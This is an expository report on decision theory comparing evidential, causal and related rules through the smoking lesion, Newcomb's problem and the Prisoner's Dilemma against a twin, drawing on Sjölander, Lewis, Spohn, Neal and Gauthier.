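The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so changing G may change A, but changing A does not change G. Each f is a function that Sjölander leaves unspecified. Each ε is an error term, which stands for everything else that affects that variable. For the lesion, this would include the parents' genes. One can also draw the equations as a diagram, with an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second.

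The error terms have to be statistically independent. If stress made people smoke and also gave them cancer, it would be part of both ε_A and ε_Y and make them dependent. The modeller would have to take stress out of the error terms and give it its own equation.

Given values for all four error terms, the equations determine a person's other variables: lesion, smoking, cancer and utility. Sjölander therefore defines an agent as one setting of the error terms, and a population as a probability distribution over these settings.

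To find out what would happen if a particular person smoked, he deletes the equation for A, replaces A with 1 in the other equations, and keeps that person's error terms. This *intervention* does not change the lesion, because A does not appear in the lesion's equation. If the person would have smoked anyway, it changes nothing. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) performs the same operation on a diagram by removing the arrows that lead into the decision.

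If U(a) is the utility a person would have after an intervention that sets A to a, and E stands for the average over the population, the two rules maximise different averages:

EDT: E(U | A = a), the average utility of the people who in fact do a

CDT: E(U(a)), the average utility if everyone did a

An invented population of 1,000 people shows how the causal and evidential rules can recommend different choices. Half of the people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Within each half, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. For everyone, smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer has a utility of -100.

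| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| People who do this | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, people with the lesion | 400 | 100 |
| Cancer rate among them | 42% | 18% |
| Cancer rate if everyone did this | 30% | 30% |
| EDT value | −32 | **−18** |
| CDT value | **−20** | −30 |

EDT recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking. Altair works out the general condition for a problem of the same form, in which a parasite causes both illness and a fondness for cats. EDT recommends the enjoyable act only if its benefit, divided by the harm of the illness, exceeds the difference in illness rates between people who do the act and people who don't. Here the benefit is a tenth of the harm and the rates differ by 0.24, so EDT would recommend smoking only if it were worth more than 24. Altair considers any such threshold a flaw in EDT, because the act does not affect the illness.

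### The agent's own model

Decision theorists usually say that the probabilities in these rules are the agent's own. Sjölander complains that their notation rarely separates what an agent believes from what is true. He adds two variables to the equations. M is the agent's model of the population, which may be wrong, and D is the decision theory that the agent follows. (Diagrams with a similar variable for the agent's rule appear in earlier work, including MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli's *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023).) The definitions then become:

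If D = EDT and M = m, then A := the a that maximises E(U | A = a; m)

If D = CDT and M = m, then A := the a that maximises E(U(a); m)

The "; m" means that each average is taken under the agent's model. An agent can therefore follow CDT perfectly and still choose badly because its model is poor.

Under these definitions, D and M determine what anyone who follows EDT or CDT does. If the lesion affects neither D nor M, it can't make such a person smoke. The correlation in the table must then come from people who follow neither theory and perhaps smoke when they feel like it. A follower of EDT who abstains because of the table is treating herself as one of these people.

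### A measure of performance

Sjölander's sharpest complaint is that decision theorists say a theory gets a case right without defining what doing well means. He cites Joyce's remark about Newcomb's problem, "I'm convinced that causal decision theory has it right here", and finds no formal support for it. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* similarly proposes a new causal theory because "a new account is needed to get all cases right". Altair does define the correct result, as the one that maximises expected utility, but he admits that intuition partly decides which result that is, and he sees the goal of decision theory as formalising that intuition.

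For his own measure, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, for example through education, and who wants the highest average utility. If U(d) is the utility a person would have if D were set to d, the measure is E(U(d)). In the invented population, imposing EDT makes everyone abstain, but 30% still get cancer, so the average is −30. Imposing CDT makes everyone smoke, for an average of −20. The −18 that made abstaining look attractive applied only to the original non-smokers, four-fifths of whom had no lesion. The whole population doesn't reach that figure under EDT because making the others abstain doesn't remove their lesions.

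His general results need two assumptions:

- The followers of each theory have a correct model of the quantity that their theory tells them to maximise.
- The theory affects utility only through the act. This would fail if following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy.

Under the first assumption, all followers of EDT do the same thing because they use the same population average, and the same holds for CDT. Under the second assumption, the average utility when everyone does a is E(U(a)), whichever theory led them to do it. CDT picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), so it does at least as well as any theory whose followers all do the same thing, including EDT.

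The proof is short because, under these assumptions, the measure is the quantity that CDT maximises. A defender of EDT can fairly object that asking what would happen if everyone adopted a rule is already a causal question. A policy-maker has good reason to ask it, but it is less clear that a single smoker does. The first assumption is also a problem, because Sjölander has the followers of EDT use the statistics of the actual population, in which some people smoke. After the intervention nobody smokes, so no average for smokers exists. He concedes a "touch of circularity" here and answers that the agent's model comes first and causes the act, so reality may later match the model.

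### Personal decision theory

Both rules, as Sjölander defines them, use population averages, and he asks why anyone should care about those instead of their own prospects. His alternative, personal decision theory (PDT), recommends the act that maximises the agent's expectation of their own utility under an intervention:

If D = PDT and M = m, then A := the a that maximises E(U(a, ε) | ε; m)

Conditioning on ε, the agent's own error terms, makes the expectation specific to that agent. Suppose that smoking is the better act for 70% of people and the worse one for 30%, and that everyone gets 1 from their better act and 0 from the other. If everyone has a correct model, everyone smokes under CDT and the average is 0.7, whereas under PDT each person chooses their better act and the average is 1. No theory can do better than one that gives every person their best act, so PDT is optimal under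 the two assumptions.

The result is true but requires the agent to know a great deal. Because the error terms determine everything, a correct model of oneself contains no uncertainty. A smoker would have to know whether she was going to get cancer, and a person who knew exactly what each option would bring would have little need for a theory of choice. The comparison also gives followers of PDT far more information than followers of CDT, so the two groups differ in more than their rules.

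Causal theorists may also deny that PDT is new. Sjölander suspects that some authors already meant CDT in this personal sense, though he found no clear statement of it. Lewis's definition comes close, since his hypotheses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, concern how the things an agent cares about depend on that agent's own present acts. On this reading, someone who follows CDT and knows that she is among the 30% will not smoke.

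### Newcomb's problem in equations

For Newcomb's problem, Sjölander lets A be 1 for taking both boxes and 0 for taking one. Y is 1 if the predictor forecast two-boxing and 0 otherwise. G now stands for whatever the predictor uses apart from the chooser's theory, such as age, sex and education. With x for the 1,000 dollars and z for the million, the equations that matter most are

Y := f_Y(G, D, ε_Y)

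A := f_A(D, M, G, ε_A)

U := xA + z(1 − Y)

The equation for the prediction Y includes the decision theory D, because a person's decision theory might show in their eye movements, body language or neural activity, and the predictor might pick this up. It leaves out the act A because the prediction comes first.

CDT and PDT both recommend two-boxing, since x is a gain whatever Y is. EDT recommends one-boxing if

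P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) > x/z

With the usual prizes x/z is 0.001, and the condition is the same as before, that the predictor's accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers add up to more than 1.001. But how well EDT performs depends on a different quantity, the amount by which two-boxing forecasts would increase if the policy-maker imposed CDT instead of EDT:

Δ = P(Y = 1 if D were CDT) − P(Y = 1 if D were EDT)

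CDT does better if Δ is below x/z, and EDT does better if it is above. Neal's statistical predictor, which uses traits such as birthplace and height, makes the same forecasts whatever theory the policy-maker imposes, so Δ is zero. The followers of CDT then average 1,000 dollars more, however accurate the predictor was in the original population. If the predictor reads faces or brains, a small effect on its forecasts is enough for EDT to do better. When Δ is one percentage point, the followers of EDT average 9,000 dollars more.

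This violates the assumption that a theory affects utility only through the act, so the proof that PDT is optimal no longer applies. Sjölander assumes for simplicity that theories recommending the same act lead to the same forecasts, which makes PDT and CDT perform equally well. He also allows for theories that randomize. For example, if a theory takes both boxes with probability p and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p², the best p is 0.0005, which yields 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

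His analysis explains why the accuracy of past predictions can't determine which theory to teach, but it doesn't settle whether two-boxing is rational once the boxes are full. Imposing a theory before the prediction gives people a disposition, and causal theorists already grant that a disposition to one-box may be worth having. A policy-maker who followed CDT would teach EDT whenever Δ was large enough, while still believing that each pupil who took one box was leaving 1,000 dollars behind.

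### What the smoker already knows

The table for the smoking lesion treats smoking as evidence of the lesion, but according to the tickle defence, the smoker's craving already provides that evidence. Ellery Eells developed the defence into a full argument that EDT recommends smoking. Khan (2023) sets out the steps of this argument in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let T be a complete description of the smoker's beliefs and desires.

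1. The lesion can influence a choice only through beliefs and desires, so among people who share T, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without: P(A | T and G) = P(A | T and not G).
2. Probabilistic independence holds in both directions, so smoking is no evidence of the lesion: P(G | T and A) = P(G | T and not A).
3. Cancer depends on the lesion and not on smoking, so smoking is no evidence of cancer either: P(Y | T and A) = P(Y | T and not A).

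If the smoker knows T, EDT uses these probabilities. Suppose 400 of the 500 people with the lesion feel a craving, and so do 100 of the 500 without it. A person who notices the craving has a 42% chance of cancer. If smoking provides no further evidence, smoking is worth 10 − 42 = −32 and abstaining is worth −42, so EDT recommends smoking.

Sjölander's definition of EDT cannot represent this argument, because it averages over everyone who smokes. To include the argument, a modeller has to add a variable for the craving, draw arrows from the lesion to the craving and from the craving to smoking, and let the agent condition on the craving's value. Whether EDT recommends smoking therefore depends on whether the modeller makes these changes before calculating anything.

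Formal treatments make this choice differently. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models decisions with category theory, a general mathematics of how processes combine. In its version, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and EDT still prescribes abstaining. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) found that they had to "formalize the problem a bit further" before they could model their own theory's choice. They stipulated that the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and that the agent chooses without knowing her own preferences. In the forum discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, someone asks whether people can't just check whether they enjoy smoking. The reply is that they can only in some versions, and that there seems to be no consensus on what the scenario is.

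In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz finds two assumptions in the tickle defence. The first is that the gene works through desire. Bas van Fraassen imagined a gene that instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies, and Schwarz agrees, that the person is then really choosing between trying to smoke and not trying, and that trying is no evidence of the gene.

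Schwarz is less convinced by the second assumption, that people know their own desires. According to decision theory, people should choose what is best by their actual beliefs and desires, and someone could do this without being able to describe them. Ahmed suggests that deliberation would reveal the desire, since a person who decides to smoke becomes confident that she will. Schwarz replies that smoking remains bad news until she is certain. Once she is certain, she has already decided, and the value of abstaining is undefined because abstaining has probability zero.

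Schwarz then fills in the story so that EDT clearly recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. The gene causes a desire so overwhelming that its carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that, and you only slightly prefer smoking. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining is excellent evidence that you are healthy. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, but he points out that he has only added details to the original.

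### A lesion that affects the decision theory

In Sjölander's notation, Neal's version of the story adds an arrow from G to D. The lesion can then make a difference even if everyone follows EDT or CDT. Eells objected that a common cause can't influence which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this assumes everyone has correctly worked out which theory is right, but the long debate about Newcomb's problem shows that careful people make mistakes about it for decades.

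The equations also show that Neal needs the woman to be ignorant of which theory she follows, rather than of what she desires. If the lesion affects smoking only by affecting D, a woman who knows which theory she follows learns nothing more about the lesion from her act, just as if she had felt the tickle. The act can be bad news only if she finds out which theory she follows by deciding. Neal stipulates something like this when he writes that no informative tickle precedes the decision. The assumption is plausible for people who have never studied decision theory, but less so for a convinced defender of EDT.

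The philosopher Simon Huttegger has tried to show how deliberation could supply the missing self-knowledge. In his model, as Khan describes it, a person who is deliberating becomes more likely to choose whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. She also learns about her own beliefs and desires, and as she does, the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing get closer. Once they are equal, her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger grants that the probabilities may never become equal if the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out.

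Khan finds that the method works less well in other problems. In one, Tereza meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. Death predicts very reliably where people will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10, and fleeing subtracts 1. Whichever city she leans towards, the other looks safer, so ordinary CDT gives no stable advice. Joyce's refined version of CDT has her flee with probability 0.474 if Death is right 99% of the time. With the same starting probabilities, the most plausible form of Huttegger's process leads a follower of EDT to stay for certain. The process reaches 0.474 only if deliberation takes a very particular route. Self-knowledge can therefore lead EDT to CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem, but it does not make the two theories equivalent.

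### More than one causal theory

Sjölander's definition of CDT is unambiguous, but it is one definition among several. Armendt counts four founding versions, by Gibbard and Harper, Brian Skyrms, Lewis, and Howard Sobel, and finds them very much alike in spirit, with differences that matter philosophically. Lewis's shows most clearly what a formula can leave open. With K for one of his complete hypotheses about what depends on the agent's acts (a *dependency hypothesis*), the value of an act is

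Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

For the smoker, we need only two states here, having the lesion and not having it. Smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 with the lesion and 10 − 10 = 0 without it. Each state has a probability of one half, so the expected value of smoking is −20, as in the table.

The formula gives this answer only for a suitable division of the possibilities. If one divides Newcomb's problem by whether the prediction is correct, as in Schmidtz and Wright's second table, the same sum gives EDT's values and favours taking one box. Lewis would reject this division because whether the prediction is correct depends on what the chooser does. To apply his formula correctly, one must therefore already know what depends on what. Sobel, Joyce and Paul Weirich have each proposed formulas that give the same result however one divides the possibilities, though these also use suppositions about what an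 act would cause.

Sjölander's equations also rely on an assumption that these versions don't all share, that each setting of the error terms fixes exactly what would happen under every act. If the act were tossing a coin, the error terms would determine how the coin would have landed even if nobody tossed it. Gibbard and Harper made a similar assumption to illustrate their theory, and Lewis designed his version to work without it. The assumption doesn't change the recommendation for smoking or for the two boxes, but a definition that everyone could accept would have to avoid it.

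### Judgement in the choice of model

Two people who accept the same equations, the same model in the agent's mind and the same measure must agree about what CDT recommends and how well it performs, which isn't true if they share only the English word "would". If they disagree, they can look for where their equations, models or measures differ, such as whether D belongs in the equation for Y or whether the smoker's craving has its own variable.

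The method has no procedure for writing those equations. Sjölander calls his equations for Newcomb's problem reasonable "according to our reading", and other readers could remove D from the equation for Y. He chose the smoking lesion for his exposition because few people dispute it, so he does give some authority to common agreement about a case. He asks critics to offer frameworks with an equally clear definition of an agent, the same separation of belief from fact, and an explicit measure of performance. A defender of common-sense judgement could accept those terms and still point out that Sjölander used common sense to decide which variables affect which.

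## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table gives the result of every pair of choices. Unlike Sjölander's equations, it leaves out what causes those choices and how likely the players are to choose alike. Two people can therefore agree on every payoff and still disagree about whether Tanya should cooperate with a psychological twin.

### How likely a match has to be

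Let R₁ be Tanya's credence that Cinque cooperates, given that she does, and R₂ her credence that he defects, given that she does. With the usual payoffs, EDT values her options at

Cooperate: 50R₁ + 10(1 − R₁) = 10 + 40R₁

Defect: 30R₂ + 70(1 − R₂) = 70 − 40R₂

Cooperating has the higher value when R₁ + R₂ is more than 1.5, so the average of the two credences must exceed 0.75. If the credences are equal, this means that the probability of a match must exceed 0.75. Against a stranger whose choice is unconnected to hers, R₁ and R₂ add up to 1 however cooperative the stranger is, so EDT recommends defecting.

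As before, CDT values defecting at 20 more than cooperating, whatever the unconditional probability p that Cinque cooperates. A closer resemblance can change p, but this changes both values by the same amount. Suppose that R₁ and R₂ are both 0.9 and Tanya thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Then p is 0.5, and CDT values cooperating at 30 and defecting at 50. If she becomes 80% confident that she will cooperate, p rises to 0.74 and the values rise to 39.6 and 59.6. If she is certain that she will cooperate and that Cinque is a perfect copy, p is 1 and the values are 50 and 70.

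In the last case, Tanya is sure she won't receive the 70. CDT still counts it because it considers what would happen if she defected and Cinque's choice stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious".

### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, changes the story so that the prizes match Newcomb's. Each prisoner may take 1,000 dollars, which counts as defecting. A prisoner who leaves the thousand gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner then receives a million. Each prisoner's situation has three features:

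1. He can take a thousand or leave it.
2. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it.
3. He gets the million only if the other prisoner leaves her thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two features, but its third is that the chooser gets the million only if a predictor foresaw that he would leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference in stages.

- The prediction need not come before the choice. Filling the box early is one way to ensure that the choice can't affect it, but a later prediction would do if the choice had no influence on it.
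- Nobody has to predict anything. The million only has to depend on a process whose outcome could justify a prediction, and a machine could pay out the money automatically.
- One such process is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the chooser in the same predicament and sees whether the replica takes the thousand.
- The replica can be imperfect. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

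Even a poor replica is enough to make the two theories conflict. Lewis takes the chooser's credence that the process is correct, conditional on each option, and averages the two. EDT recommends leaving the thousand when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If each dollar is worth the same, the threshold is 0.5005. For Tanya, defecting adds 20 to her payoff and Cinque's cooperation adds 40, so r is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.75.

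Lewis would take the thousand in both problems, no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were that they would decide alike. He used the equivalence against people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too bizarre to teach anything, because Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

Leslie (1991) drew the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He imagined having an exact double in the other half of the universe. To kill a bird there, he would only need to throw a stone in his own half, because his double could not fail to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing". He granted that it is not true causation but thought it just as good for getting things done. He and Lewis could agree about the physics, but they disagree about whether to hold the double's act fixed when asking what would happen if one acted differently.

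### Sobel's and Bermúdez's objections

Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems. He argued that two players who are nearly certain to choose alike need not each treat their own choice as evidence of the other's. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tanya is 98% sure that she will defect, because she needs the money, and 98% sure that Cinque will defect, for the unrelated reason that he is angry with her. The chance that their choices match is then about 96%. But he is 98% likely to defect even if she cooperates, so R₁ is 0.02, R₂ is 0.98 and their average is only 0.5. EDT values cooperating at 10.8 and defecting at 30.8.

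Sobel's example shows that the threshold of 0.75 applies to conditional credences, not to the overall chance of a match. It is a weaker objection to Lewis, who defined reliability conditionally. Lewis also allowed that a case in which nobody has reason to leave the thousand "might legitimately be called" a version of Newcomb's problem. Someone who counts a case as Newcomb's problem only when the two theories conflict will side with Sobel.

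In 2013 José Luis Bermúdez argued that Lewis's conditions, which put each player in the position of Newcomb's chooser, turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different problem. Under those conditions, he reasoned, each player would have to be highly confident that the other was similar enough to serve as a simulation. A player with that confidence could not take seriously the two outcomes in which the choices differ, but a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma needs all four outcomes.

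Because the threshold is low, much of this objection does not apply to imperfect twins. If R₁ and R₂ are both 0.8 and Tanya is undecided, she gives each mismatched outcome a probability of 10%, yet EDT already recommends cooperating. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also defends Lewis's original position. Bermúdez's objection is stronger for a perfect twin, because the mismatched outcomes then have zero probability. A causal theorist can reply that dominance only requires that these outcomes would happen if one player chose differently.

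Bermúdez later added that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strategic problem, in which each player has to consider another chooser, while the predictor in Newcomb's problem is not really a player. Neal considers this a dispute about terms that does not settle what either prisoner should do. The predictor can also be a player if it has preferences of its own. *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (Sobel 1991) describes versions in which the chooser and the predictor both prefer correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing.

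### Superrationality and the charge of a missing option

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that players did not need to be twins to have reason to cooperate. In a 1983 *Scientific American* column, he introduced *superrational* players, who assume that others as rational as themselves will reach the same answer to the same problem, as people do in arithmetic. They therefore choose the answer that would be best if everybody gave it, which in a symmetrical Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate.

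Hofstadter tried this by inviting twenty friends to play. Each sent in a single choice, which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned 3 dollars each and two defectors earned 1 dollar each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 5 dollars and the cooperator nothing. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned 43 dollars and each cooperator 15. If all of them had cooperated, each would have earned 57 dollars. Being clever and facing the same problem were not enough to make the friends choose alike. This doesn't refute superrationality, because they may not have been superrational.

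The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues similarly that players who reason identically are choosing only between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, since one can't cooperate while the other defects.

The economist Ken Binmore calls this the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that two rational players in the same position will make the same choice. But he argues that they reach this choice by comparing their options, so it doesn't remove any options beforehand. Tanya can defect whatever Cinque does. If something physically prevented the players from choosing differently from each other, they would be playing another game, with only two outcomes. Binmore holds that in the actual game, identical rational players both defect, and so still make the same choice.

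The best reply is that the argument from similarity can leave all four outcomes in the table, as long as Tanya regards the mismatched ones as unlikely given either choice. If R₁ and R₂ are both 0.9, EDT recommends cooperating even though she is free to defect and might be wrong about Cinque.

This reply assumes more than symmetry. EDT recommends cooperation only if Tanya believes that anything that led her to cooperate would probably have led Cinque to cooperate too. Suppose instead that she is convinced that rational players defect and that Cinque is rational. If she cooperated, she might conclude that she had made a mistake and that he had not. R₁ would then be close to 0 and R₂ close to 1, and EDT would recommend defecting.

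### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tried to turn the argument from similarity into a theory of rational play. In *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007), he agrees with the conclusion of the symmetry argument but finds the argument "too quick", because mutual defection is symmetrical too. He also points out that the argument is hard to apply when the players are in different positions.

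Spohn starts from one probability distribution over pairs of choices, which both players believe. Let P(b | a) be the probability that the other player does b given that one does a oneself. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for each player, every act a with a positive probability satisfies

Σ P(b | a) × u(a and b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′ and b)

for every alternative a′. Each player thus maximises expected utility in EDT's sense, given beliefs that both players share. In a Nash equilibrium, the choices are independent, so the probability of b is the same on both sides.

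Spohn uses the same payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma as this report, but on a different scale. In one family of equilibria, both players cooperate with the same probability x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. When x is 0.5, the probabilities are as follows.

| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| **Tanya defects** | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If Tanya cooperates, Cinque cooperates with probability 0.75, so she expects 40. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.25, so she again expects 40. In general, R₁ is (1 + x)/2 and R₂ is 1 − x/2, where x is the probability that a player cooperates. They add up to 1.5 for every x between 0 and 1, the threshold at which EDT is indifferent, so all these mixed equilibria lie on it. The expected payoff is 30 + 20x, which rises from 30 to 50 as x increases. There are also asymmetrical equilibria.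 For example, one player can cooperate two-thirds of the time and expect 30 while the other cooperates one-third of the time and expects 50.

Robert Aumann's better-known *correlated equilibrium* also lets the players' choices depend on each other, but the only one here is mutual defection. In Aumann's setup, a mediator draws a pair of choices from the table and privately tells each player what to do. Suppose that when Tanya is told to cooperate, Cinque cooperates with probability 0.75. Aumann's test, like CDT, keeps that probability fixed when she considers defecting, which would then be worth 60, so she defects. Spohn's test, like EDT, lets it fall to 0.25.

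Probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined when both players are certain to cooperate. Spohn therefore treats certainty as the limit of a sequence of distributions that each give every outcome a positive probability. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if R₂ approaches a value of at least 0.5, and mutual defection is one if R₁ approaches a value of at most 0.5. So whether a player has reason to stay with an outcome depends on her beliefs about an act she is sure neither player will perform. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter definition of dependency equilibrium that excludes some Nash equilibria, whereas Spohn's includes them all.

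Critics may suspect the theory of magical thinking because it seems to let Tanya's choice influence Cinque's. In *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript with the same main title, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus reply that choices can be correlated without influencing each other if they have a common cause. For example, two criminals with a long shared career have had many chances to form connected habits and expectations, and can keep these after the police separate them. A causal theorist may answer that choosing is an intervention that cuts the choice off from its causes, as in Sjölander's equations. Spohn and colleagues respond that decision theory itself explains choices by beliefs and desires, so these can link the players' choices.

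The common cause explains why the players' choices are correlated, but causal theorists never had to deny that they are. Spohn writes that the players are free to maintain or break their "entanglement", and that they defect if they break it. According to CDT, each player gains 20 by breaking it, whatever the other does.

His definition also allows many equilibria. Spohn and colleagues point out that cooperation is rationally required only with a further rule, such as choosing an equilibrium when no other is better for every player. Without such a rule, two people could apply the definition correctly and reach different verdicts. They could also disagree about which distribution describes the players.

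### Players from the same population

Neal analyzes the similarity between players differently. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged to pay the other a million dollars. At the last moment, each learns she can cancel that payment and send herself 1,000 dollars instead. Neither knows much about how the other makes decisions. Neal observes that if Sue is a fairly good simulation of Alice, she is just as good a simulation of any other embezzler of the same type, so her choice is not an individual prediction about Alice. He therefore compares the case to his impersonal Newcomb problem, in which one forecast covers everybody, and concludes that Alice should defect.

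On this account, Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's only because it is evidence about the share of people like her who cooperate. If Alice already knew that share, and people chose independently, she would learn nothing more about Sue from her own choice. Otherwise, how much she learns depends on her prior beliefs. With Neal's prizes, EDT recommends cooperating as long as her earlier evidence amounts to fewer than 1,000 observed choices, split evenly between cooperating and defecting.

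With the usual payoffs, EDT requires much stronger evidence to recommend cooperating. Suppose that Tanya at first considers every possible share of cooperators equally likely. If she cooperates, the probability that another member of the population also cooperates rises from one half to two-thirds. If she defects, the probability that the other member defects also rises from one half to two-thirds. Both R₁ and R₂ are below 0.75, so EDT favors defecting, which it values at 43.3, over cooperating, which it values at 36.7. Even if Tanya follows EDT, belonging to the same population as Cinque would not justify cooperating with him unless she already had reason to think that nearly all its members tend to make the same choice.

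Cooperators can still do better on average when players come from several groups. This can happen, for example, with two groups of equal size, one with 90% cooperators and the other with 10%, if everyone plays against a member of their own group.

| | Average for cooperators | Average for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative group | 46 | 66 |
| Uncooperative group | 14 | 34 |
| Everyone | 42.8 | 37.2 |

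On Neal's view, Tanya should defect here because she can't choose her group. He attributes any remaining discomfort to a moral objection to players who care only about themselves. Defenders of EDT will answer, as they did about Newcomb's boxes, that a player who doesn't know her group should look at the bottom row.

Neal's comparison fits strangers better than twins. If Cinque shares Tanya's particular habits of thought, his choice predicts hers better than it predicts a randomly chosen prisoner's, so the prediction is specific to her. Neal argues for one-boxing against a predictor that simulates the chooser because the chooser might be the simulation. That reason doesn't apply to the twin dilemma, because Tanya's copy is a second player with his own payoff, and her choice can help him but not herself.

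### What "similar" has to mean

People often describe the other player simply as a "similar reasoner". This can mean several things, and EDT's verdict depends on which one is meant. In the examples below, Tanya knows in what sense Cinque is similar to her.

| What they share | Example | R₁ | R₂ | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected choice | Both will probably defect, for unrelated reasons | 0.02 | 0.98 | Defect |
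| The reasoning | Both work through the same argument, but Cinque slips one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | Cooperate |
| The program, but not the inputs | A guard tells only Cinque that his partner has confessed, and the program defects on hearing this | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| The program and the inputs | Exact copies receive exactly the same information | 1 | 1 | Cooperate |

If Tanya didn't know about the guard in the third example, she might rely on her resemblance to Cinque, cooperate, and get 10 while he got 70. Even the last example requires a program without random steps. If each copy decided by tossing its own fair coin, R₁ and R₂ would both be 0.5, so EDT would recommend defecting.

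Sharing a line of reasoning also has to mean more than starting with the same inclinations. If Tanya already knows which way she is inclined, a version of the tickle defence suggests that her final choice gives her no further evidence about Cinque. Ahmed replies, in a passage that Neal quotes, that the players may share a mechanism of deliberation whose result isn't settled by their initial beliefs, desires and inclinations. Tanya can then learn the result only by deciding.

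CDT recommends defecting in all four examples because Tanya's choice doesn't cause Cinque's in any of them. FDT recommends cooperating with the exact copy because it treats both choices as the output of one decision function. In program games, players can check how alike they are by reading each other's programs.

Intuitions about twins are an unreliable guide because people find it hard not to care about someone who is just like them. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* removes this sympathy by pairing humanity with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The two have to share a substance that can either cure a fatal disease or produce paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and yields two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion people and yields one paperclip. If only humanity defects, it saves three billion people and the machine gets no paperclips;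 if only the machine defects, it gets three paperclips and nobody is saved.

Humanity and the machine share no aims, but both face a Prisoner's Dilemma and could use the same method to decide what to do. Whether they count as similar reasoners depends on whether similarity requires only the same method or also the same inputs to it, such as aims.

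## The rule "cooperate only with those who cooperate"

The argument for cooperating with a twin relies on a guess about how alike the two players are. A more cautious player, Tanya, could instead follow the rule "cooperate with those who cooperate, and defect against everyone else". The rule is clear when the other player's move is fixed. Tanya cooperates with someone who always cooperates and defects against someone who always defects.

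If Tanya and Cinque both follow this rule, each cooperates exactly when the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy this condition, so the rule doesn't determine whether they get 50 each or 30 each. If Cinque were instead a contrarian who cooperates exactly when Tanya defects, no pair of moves would satisfy both rules.

The rule also doesn't specify how Tanya should find out what Cinque will do. Neither player sees the other's move before choosing, so she has to predict his. If she does this by working through his reasoning, she reaches the point where he works through hers, and the process never ends.

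### Constrained maximisers

David Gauthier based a theory of morality on a rule of this kind in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever best serves her own aims. A constrained maximiser gives up the gains from exploiting others only when dealing with people who do the same. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the constrained maximiser's disposition because no other attainable disposition brings more utility, and that it is rational to act on the disposition once someone has it.

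Gauthier did not assume that people could read each other's minds. He called them "translucent", meaning that they can judge one another's dispositions better than by guessing. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for one of her own kind and cooperates while he defects. In all other meetings, both players defect. With the usual payoffs, the averages are

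Constrained: 30 + 20rp − 20(1 − r)q

Straightforward: 30 + 40rq

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r. If constrained maximisers make up half the population, p has to be more than three times q. For example, when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, they average 36 and straightforward maximisers average 34.

This calculation assumes that two constrained maximisers cooperate once they recognise each other. The philosopher Holly Smith objected in 1991 that Gauthier had not shown this. If each cooperates only when she expects the other to, Tanya must know both that Cinque is a constrained maximiser and that he expects her to cooperate. But whether he expects that depends on whether she expects him to cooperate, so they could both defect and still be constrained maximisers.

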